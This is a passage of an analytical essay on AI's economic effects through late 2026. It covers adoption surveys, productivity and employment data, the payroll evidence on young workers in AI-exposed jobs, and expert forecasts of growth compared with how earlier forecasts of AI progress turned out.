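Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, question whether these models count the right unit. They work at Google DeepMind, where Alex Imas is director of AGI economics and Shane Legg is a co-founder. In a summary on Substack, Imas writes that AI agents have improved exponentially while the economy seems almost unchanged. He argues that this is partly because people have been studying single agents, when organisations are what compete in an economy.

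The essay describes two thresholds: competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, and coordination, which is agents' ability to cooperate. At an airline, a highly competent agent might judge refund claims better than any clerk. But a difficult claim also involves the fraud team, the lawyers, the accountants and the customer's bank, and people have to pass information among these groups and settle disagreements. If agents can't do this coordination, the airline keeps its structure and most of its staff.

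AI could master either ability first, and Imas and colleagues reserve the term "artificial superintelligence" for AI that is extremely good at both. They expect the most visible changes to come from coordination, because the difficulty of coordinating limits the size of firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organising one more activity inside it costs as much as buying it from someone else. Large organisations are difficult to run partly because so many people have to keep each other informed. Growing a team from 10 people to 100 raises the number of possible pairs of colleagues from 45 to 4,950. If agents could coordinate at very low cost, a single firm might grow far larger than any today.

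Coordination may not be a separate threshold. A sufficiently competent agent might handle the whole claim alone, with no need to coordinate. Copies of one model can also share complete records instantly, which people can't do. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so one agent may approve an error that a human colleague would have caught. Google's team of agents built an operating system, which shows that agents can already divide up a large job, though people may have done much of the coordination when they wrote the very long prompt.

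Researchers could test the theory by giving the same project to 1, 10 and 100 agents and recording how much more the larger teams achieve. Imas notes that most benchmarks don't yet track how well agents work together. If large firms reorganised around AI while teams of agents still performed poorly, the theory would be wrong. If agents got better at teamwork and firms stayed the same, some other obstacle, such as liability or regulation, would be more important.

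Its other main prediction is that AI will affect wages before it affects employment or market structure. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news account of the essay, gives the first effect as a 30% fall in experts' pay with no layoffs. This could happen, for example, if AI supplies the specialist knowledge but the airline still needs a person to do the rest of the work. More people could then do the expert's job, so the airline could pay less for it without cutting any posts.

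Korinek and colleagues get a different pattern because they assume that wages adjust slowly, closing half of the gap to their new level in a year. In their substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9%, while cognitive wages end up only 0.3% below where they would have been. Firms wouldn't need many layoffs for this, because about 0.63% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times, and leaving six months' worth of those jobs unfilled would account for the whole decline. Cognitive workers' pay still falls by about 6% relative to other workers' pay, so the two predictions are less opposed than they first appear.

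Payroll records could show which pattern comes first, provided researchers follow the same people over time. If firms stop hiring juniors, average pay in an occupation rises even when nobody gets a raise, which could hide a fall in experts' wages.

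## What the economic data show up to late 2026

Most American economic statistics from 2026 look ordinary. Many people use AI a little, productivity is growing at an unremarkable rate and unemployment is low. The exceptions are a boom in building data centres and weak hiring of young people in occupations where AI can do a lot of the work.

### How many people use AI

A quarter of American workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Use is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so older figures aren't directly comparable.

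Gallup surveyed employees instead of businesses for *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). It found that 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. The first figure is higher than the Census Bureau's partly because the Bureau counts a corner shop and a large office equally, and because employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

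The share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on their operating profit was unchanged at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026). Profits are an imperfect test because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. If every airline processes refunds more cheaply and cuts its fares, none of them earns more. But a company that had handed a large part of its work to AI would probably notice some effect, so the figure suggests that most have not done so.

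All three surveys count a clerk who asks AI to polish an email the same way they count an airline whose AI agent issues refunds on its own.

### Asking for help or handing over the task

Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring the move to autonomy. It sorts uses of Claude into "automation", where the user hands over a task, and "augmentation", where the user learns from Claude, asks for feedback or works through the task with it.

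Anthropic's September 2025 report classed about half of conversations on Claude.ai, its public website, as automation. The share was 77% among businesses that connect Claude to their own software. Anthropic reported that by November 2025, automation on Claude.ai had fallen four points to 45% and augmentation had risen five points to 52%. Augmentation reached 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Automation also fell sharply in the business data, though PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

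People using Claude.ai were therefore no more inclined to delegate in February 2026 than in the previous summer. Over roughly the same period, the best time horizon METR had measured rose from 3.6 hours to about 12. This is some of the most direct evidence for the gradual view, since it suggests that people do not automatically hand over more of their work when models improve.

The index counts conversations, however, and one conversation can now cover much more work. Suppose 45 conversations delegate a task and 52 ask for help, and each covers ten minutes of human work. Delegation then accounts for 46% of the work. If the delegated tasks grow to an hour each, delegation accounts for 84% of the work, but the index stays the same. People may also take their larger tasks to other products. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) began publishing separate figures for chat and for Cowork, its agent for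 office tasks, which should make such a shift easier to see.

The 77% figure for businesses, by contrast, can overstate automation. An airline's software might send every refund request to Claude for a summary and show the result to a clerk, who decides. This looks like automation because no person takes part in the exchange with Claude, but Claude is only advising the clerk. A better index would weight each task by how long it takes a person and record whether anyone approved the result.

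### Growth and productivity

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Axios (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). The government had revised its estimate upwards, partly because of business investment in AI and partly because of consumer spending.

According to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Lichtenberg, American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. Spread over about four years, that would add roughly half a percentage point a year to growth. The building boom's true contribution is smaller, because GDP measures domestic production and many of the chips are imported.

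A data centre adds to GDP while builders are working on it, even if nobody ever uses its computers. The boom therefore shows how much companies expect from AI and how fast they can spend money. That is a point in favour of the rapid view, but it isn't evidence that AI is doing people's work.

Productivity is a better test of that. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026). The economist Dean Baker, who doubts that AI will cause a boom, points out in *Will AI take all of our jobs?* (2026) that American productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973 without mass unemployment.

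The 2.1% figure rules out a very large effect so far, but it is consistent with either a small effect or none. In the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, AI was doing about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026. At Acemoglu's average cost saving of 14.4%, that would have raised productivity by a total of 0.2% over more than three years. That effect is too small to detect in figures that often change by more from one quarter to the next.

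AI users also worked 90 minutes longer a day than non-users, according to a report by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak cited in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). This may be because busy people are more likely to try AI. But if AI does lead people to work longer hours, output can rise without any gain in output per hour.

### Layoffs and labour's share of income

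Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. Unemployment can stay low when hiring is weak because firms aren't dismissing many people either.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that had little to do with AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, points out that companies may cut jobs to pay for AI whether or not AI can do the work.

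Challenger's monthly figures are a good reason not to rely on these counts. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers did not change that much in five months, so the counts must depend heavily on which companies happen to announce cuts and how they explain them.

In June, Goldman Sachs also estimated statistically that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, with the weakness in fields such as marketing, graphic design and customer service. Meanwhile, construction connected to data centres employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend predicts, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

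*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects the low-hire, low-fire job market to last another year and thinks larger layoffs are delayed. Sceptics quoted there reply that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. Those reasons might not weaken as AI improves.

Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (December 2026). If the trend holds, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which the share is below half. Economists would expect this if machines were taking over work, but the share was falling long before ChatGPT. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) reviews explanations that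 include globalisation, weaker unions and the market power of large firms, and concludes that the published studies together explain the decline many times over. High profits at chip makers could also lower the share without AI replacing anyone.

Labour's share of GDP can also fall without workers earning less. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), Tabarrok illustrates this with the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows enough to keep total labour income almost unchanged. If the share falls from 50% to 49.6%, the economy needs to grow by only 0.8% to offset it.

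### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) update a study they first published in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks.

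Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group rose by about 4%.

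The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hardly changed, even among new recruits, which fits poorly with the prediction by Imas and colleagues that AI will affect wages before employment. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the exposed occupations.

The study also uses Anthropic's index to distinguish delegation from assistance. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, and was flat or rising where users mostly ask for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained through practice, and new graduates have mostly book knowledge.

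Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that none of this proves AI is the cause. They checked several other explanations by adjusting for each one and then comparing the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The table gives the gap in employment growth between these two groups for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points.

| Adjusted for | Firms tracked since 2018 | Firms tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
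| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains at least half. The gap that remains after adjusting for all three could be due to chance. Education's large share might mean that the job market has worsened for graduates in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their studies. Or adjusting for education might remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at what universities teach.

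The pandemic also complicates the timing, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and then fell back. But that reversal was over by November 2022, and the gap has kept widening for more than three years since.

A comparison with national data is more damaging. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP records. It was only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an estimate consistent with no gap. ADP's clients include too many large firms to represent the whole economy. In their study summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to revised population weights in the Census data. They also note that separate government records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry.

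Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to look for signs that AI had raised unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25. They studied June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is usually highest. Unemployment among these graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one did not change this result.

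The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and takes warehouse work instead still counts as employed. In the ADP data, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. The household survey also includes few people in each age group and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect.

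Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo blames the general lack of hiring, which hurts newcomers most. This is plausible for young people as a whole but doesn't explain why those in less exposed jobs did so much better. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Erik Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026).

The timing is a harder problem for Brynjolfsson's reading, because the gap began to open in 2023, when the best AI could finish tasks that take a person about four minutes. Employers may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do. AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but the range of estimates is too wide to say by how much. Even a large effect wouldn't show that AI was acting alone, because a firm also needs fewer juniors if its senior staff get more done with an AI assistant.

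Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs found that workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest when they lose their jobs. This is compatible with the payroll data if few experienced workers lose their jobs but those who do have trouble finding another.

### Three economists on the same figures

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal held a debate among David Autor, Martha Gimbel and Anton Korinek on whether an "AI jobs apocalypse" was coming (MIT, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026).

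Autor, a labour economist at MIT, expects people to remain valuable. "Technology automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work," he said, according to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*. The difference between delegated and assisted work in the payroll study fits his first two claims, that technology automates and complements. His third claim rests mostly on history, because new kinds of work take longer to appear in statistics.

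Gimbel's group, the Yale Budget Lab, reported in April that its data on AI and jobs "largely reflects stability", according to Winsome Marketing. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she still asks how painful the transition will be. A low unemployment rate is a poor guide to this, because it reveals little about how long a displaced designer will take to find comparable work.

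Korinek is more pessimistic about where the economy is heading. He has predicted that if AI companies achieve artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that ends up rewarding workers (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Evidence from 2026 can hardly count against this, because the prediction is about AI that can do nearly everything.

The Carnegie Endowment divides the dispute into two questions: how soon AI will do many tasks reliably, and how quickly new jobs will replace the old ones. It puts Korinek among "the alarmed" and Autor, with a qualification, among "the excited", while Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu are "the patient". Autor and Korinek therefore differ mainly over the second question, and someone who holds the rapid view could agree with either. Too few people have lost work to AI to tell from current figures how well the economy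 replaces jobs.

### Why the delay fits both views

Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, attributes the lack of a productivity boom to a "J-curve", in which productivity dips or stagnates before it rises. He debated the subject with Jason Furman, a former White House economist, at Harvard in September 2026, as 赵 reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. McCrory estimates that today's models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over ten years. The models can't be adding that much yet, because that would leave only 0.3 points of the current 2.1% productivity growth for everything else.

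Suppose an airline has 100 refund clerks and assigns ten of them to connect AI to its booking system and rewrite its procedures. The other 90 each handle 5% more refunds with AI's help, so the department processes 94.5% as many as before. Measured productivity dips by 5.5% because the statistics include the ten clerks' hours but not the value of the new system. The gain appears only when the system works and the ten clerks return to other duties.

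Supporters of the gradual view expect this stage to be long because every firm has to reorganise separately, while supporters of the rapid view expect it to end once agents can reliably take over whole tasks and help with the reorganisation. Both therefore expect heavy use and ordinary productivity growth in 2026, so another year of 2% growth would do little to show which view is right.

Any productivity gain should show up in individual industries sooner than in the national total. If productivity growth in an industry that makes up 5% of the economy rose by five percentage points, national growth would rise by only 0.25 percentage points. Researchers could record when each industry began delegating a substantial share of its working time to AI and how long its productivity took to respond. They could start with computing and publishing, which adopted AI early. If productivity responded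 within a year or two, and sooner in each new industry, that would favour the rapid view. If delegation became common and productivity was still flat five years later, the gradual view would look much stronger.

The remaining possibility is that people don't delegate more to AI. If they still mostly ask it for help in 2028, even though models can finish a month's work in tests, the obstacle is more likely to be reliability or trust than the time firms need to reorganise.

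## What experts forecast and how past forecasts fared

The economic statistics of 2026 fit both views, so the two sides argue largely about forecasts. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected AI to improve greatly by 2030 but the American economy to grow at close to its usual rate. Several groups have checked older forecasts about AI. Most forecasters underestimated how fast models would improve and how much revenue they would generate, while some famous predictions that AI would replace workers were premature.

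### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 at think tanks and similar organisations. Superforecasters are people with some of the best records in forecasting tournaments. The survey took about eight hours, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour.

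Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and gave the odds of each.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student | Laboratory systems make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Nearly all of those that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
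| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average odds | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters' | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| The public's | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts put the combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios at 62%, and economists put it at 61%. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used, but they count an ability only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

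The 14% is participants' average estimate of the chance that a panel of experts would pick the rapid scenario as the best match, so AI could fall short of parts of that description and still count as rapid. A few high estimates pull the average up, and the median economist gave 10%.

These odds are already somewhat out of date. The best models of late 2026 have a time horizon of about a working week, which puts them between the slow and moderate scenarios on software four years early, though freelance work is messier than METR's tasks. In February 2026 the Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to another group of experts, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, but Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts.

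### Growth, work and wealth

Economists' median forecast for American growth is 2.5% a year in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, compared with 2.4% in the five years to 2025. Although this is close to the recent rate, it is higher than most official and private forecasts. Eight of the nine for the first period are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two available for the second are 1.3% and 1.6%.

The groups differ more when they assume the rapid scenario. The table gives their median forecasts for around 2050. For growth, the brackets show the median low and high estimates (the 10th and 90th percentiles). Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62%. The richest tenth of households owned 71% of wealth in 2023.

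| Group | Growth, all scenarios | Growth if rapid | Participation if rapid | Richest tenth's share of wealth if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 55.0% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 54.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 57.7% | 80% |

The gap between economists' and AI experts' growth forecasts compounds over time. In 20 years, an economy growing 3.5% a year doubles, while one growing 5.3% a year becomes 2.8 times as large. AI experts also expect workers to do worse. In the rapid scenario, they forecast 8% unemployment in 2050 and a fall in labour's share of output to 40%, while economists forecast 6% and 45%.

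Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs in the rapid scenario. The economists forecast labor force participation in 2050 of 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Applied to 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down. Some of them might leave work by choice, for example because their investments had done well.

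The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were about the worst outcomes. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario and found roughly a one-in-seven chance that labour force participation would be below 45% in 2050. That would mean tens of millions fewer people working or looking for work.

Economists and the public disagree more about policy than about the economy. Only 14% of economists support a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public. Economists prefer retraining for displaced workers, which 72% of them support.

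### Where the economists disagree

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the forecasts into four parts. Variance measures how spread out the possible results are.

A made-up example with two economists shows how it works. Ana gives rapid AI a 10% chance and expects growth of 2% without it and 3% with it. Ben gives it a 20% chance and expects 3% and 4%. Both think their growth forecasts could easily be wrong by 1.2 points (one standard deviation) even if they knew which scenario would happen. When two equally likely values are d apart, their variance is (d/2)². The four parts are then roughly:

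- Uncertainty about growth within a scenario: 1.2² = 1.44.
- Disagreement about growth within a scenario: Ana and Ben are one point apart, so this is (1/2)² = 0.25.
- Uncertainty about which scenario will happen: chance × (1 − chance) × (difference in growth)², which is 0.09 for Ana and 0.16 for Ben, or 0.125 on average.
- Disagreement about the odds: Ben's extra 10% chance of rapid AI is worth only 0.1 points of growth, so this is (0.1/2)² = 0.0025.

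The exact method weights Ana and Ben by how likely each thinks a scenario is, which changes the shares in the example by less than three percentage points.

| Source of variance | Ana and Ben | Economists: growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 79% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 14% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
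| Uncertainty about the scenario | 7% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the odds | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario contributes about 50 times as much to the variance as disagreement about how likely each scenario is. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Even so, most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. The economics blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) also highlights the small role of the scenarios, and predicts that the study's estimates will remain the best available for some time.

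One reason the conclusion is weaker than it sounds is that it depends on the economists' belief that rapid AI would add only about a point to growth. If Ana and Ben both thought it would add 30 points, their different odds would put their forecasts three points further apart, and disagreement about the odds would matter most. The calculation therefore describes people who already doubt that capable AI would transform the economy, and it can't show that they are right.

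Second, disagreement within a scenario includes disagreement about ordinary matters such as immigration and trade. About two thirds of the within-scenario disagreement about growth to 2030 comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. The other third comes from the rapid scenario, even though it has only 14% odds, so economists do disagree much more about a world with very capable AI.

Third, the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists could both choose the moderate scenario even if one expects AI to do most work by 2035 and the other thinks it never will. The method would then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics, so the results for 2030 are more convincing than those for 2050.

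### Is 3.5% growth too low?

In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical work and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Growth of 3.5% seems very low for such a world. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% even though AI does less than half of cognitive work.

A superforecaster who took part in the survey makes this objection in Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). The writer gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and predicted that the economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% range of 11% to 85%. At 32%, the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years. The writer argues that AI as capable as a person amounts to very fast population growth, limited mainly by how quickly factories can build robots. New companies run mostly by AI could also replace old ones that were slow to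 adopt it.

The economists gave several reasons for expecting less. The most common was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some also pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

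These reasons explain the 2030 forecast better than the 2050 one. By 2050 firms would have had 20 years to adopt AI, and the economists expect people to use it for 62% of working hours in the rapid scenario, so slow adoption can't be the main reason for slow growth.

One economist suggested a better explanation, that growth is fastest while firms are adopting a technology and falls once most have done so. Participants forecast growth only for 2025–2029, before the scenario's deadline, and 2045–2049, long after it, so the survey didn't cover the years in between, when a boom would be most likely. Bayesian Investor replies that growth wouldn't return to normal, because a shortage of workers would no longer hold it back.

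The economists also expect a bigger change than their GDP forecast alone shows. They expect fewer people to be working and output per hour to grow 4% a year, about twice the current rate and faster than in the boom after the Second World War.

Even so, 3.5% is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the scenario, which leaves few bottlenecks except rules, raw materials and the time it takes to build things. Karger and colleagues suggest that some participants relied too heavily on the historical data the survey displayed next to each question. Others may not have believed the scenario. But besides capable AI, 32% requires that robots multiply quickly, governments allow it, and nothing else become scarce for two decades.

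Bayesian Investor also suspects that the survey missed the AI company employees who expect the biggest changes, because they were least willing to give up a day's work for it. This is possible, since Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and only 121 are in the final sample. The researchers adjusted the economists' results for experience and location, but nobody knows what the people who declined think about AI.

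### Eighteen months of forecasts

No one can score forecasts for 2050 yet, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

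| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* team | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
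| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd's forecast was higher than most, but he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030. The revenue figures are annualised, so they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.

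Todd, who has argued since early 2025 that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, also reviews his own forecasts. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may be too high. He says two mistakes led him to predict slower progress than occurred. He assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again, and he treated test scores as if they rose in a straight line. Low scores tend to grow exponentially, so a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%.

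Scoring forecasts before their deadlines biases the results toward finding that forecasts were too slow. In October 2026, Todd could already show that a forecast for December was too slow, because AI had passed it. A forecast that seemed too fast could still come true, so he couldn't yet count it as a miss. The results are also not independent, because a single surprise, that progress stayed on its faster trend, explains much of the table.

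### Other scorings, and forecasts that were too fast

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, scored 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025 after that date had passed, and the results were more mixed. Most of the forecasters were early in their AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

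| Measure | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

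These enthusiasts predicted FrontierMath almost exactly, while Todd, forecasting months later, expected AI to reach only 32% by the end of 2026. The people most convinced of rapid progress did well on test scores, but even they underestimated revenue by nearly half. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure; the companies were earning about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Even from that level, the doubling or tripling that many forecasters expected within a year would have brought revenue to at most $19 billion, and it grew almost fivefold.

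Earlier forecasts erred in the same direction. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress but overestimated improvements in climate technology, so they weren't sceptical of all new technology.

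The superforecasters later remained cautious about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of them expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. By Todd's count, AI had already reached 53% on the test at the end of 2025.

Public predictions have often been too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent ones with a clear result, and four of them failed:

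- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Of the five forecasts, only the one that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Five forecasts chosen because they drew attention can't give a reliable success rate. The others missed by very different margins. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, so Amodei's forecast was off by less than a year within his own company. Hospitals still employ radiologists five years after Hinton's date.

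Three of the four failed forecasts were about AI taking over people's work, while the successful one was about an exam. The slow forecasts that Todd and Epoch AI describe were mostly about tests too. This pattern fits a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The main exception is revenue, which has grown faster than either group expected.

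### Does a good record on tests carry over to the economy?

Skill at predicting AI test scores is weak evidence of skill at predicting AI's effects on the wider economy. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 predicted test scores no more accurately than those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects AGI to take decades partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, so a record score on FrontierMath doesn't count against his forecast.

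Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario only a 12.6% chance, but they have repeatedly underestimated AI, which is a reason to raise the odds. If economists raised their own odds from 14% to 50% and kept their growth forecasts for each scenario, their overall forecast for 2050 would rise only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. They would forecast explosive growth only if they changed their view of how capable AI affects an economy, and none of the forecasts scored so far tests that view.

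Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, so this part of the record supports neither view.

Revenue is better evidence than test scores because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. But $100 billion in revenue is only about 0.3% of American GDP, and much of it comes from outside the United States. It also includes subscriptions to chatbots that only give advice. If revenue tripled every year for three more years, it would reach $2.7 trillion, or about 8% of today's American GDP. AI's economic effects would then be hard to miss, so either revenue growth will soon slow or many economists will turn out to be wrong.

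The economists' forecast of adoption will be the easiest to check soon. They expect generative AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.4% in 2024. If Todd's figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 measures the same thing, another year of growth at a similar rate would bring it to nearly 10%, about three years early. The economists would then have underestimated how fast AI spreads, and they expected modest economic growth mainly because they thought it would spread slowly. The share of working hours that AI assists with still wouldn't measure how much work AI does alone.

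## Military AI, from advice to autonomous weapons

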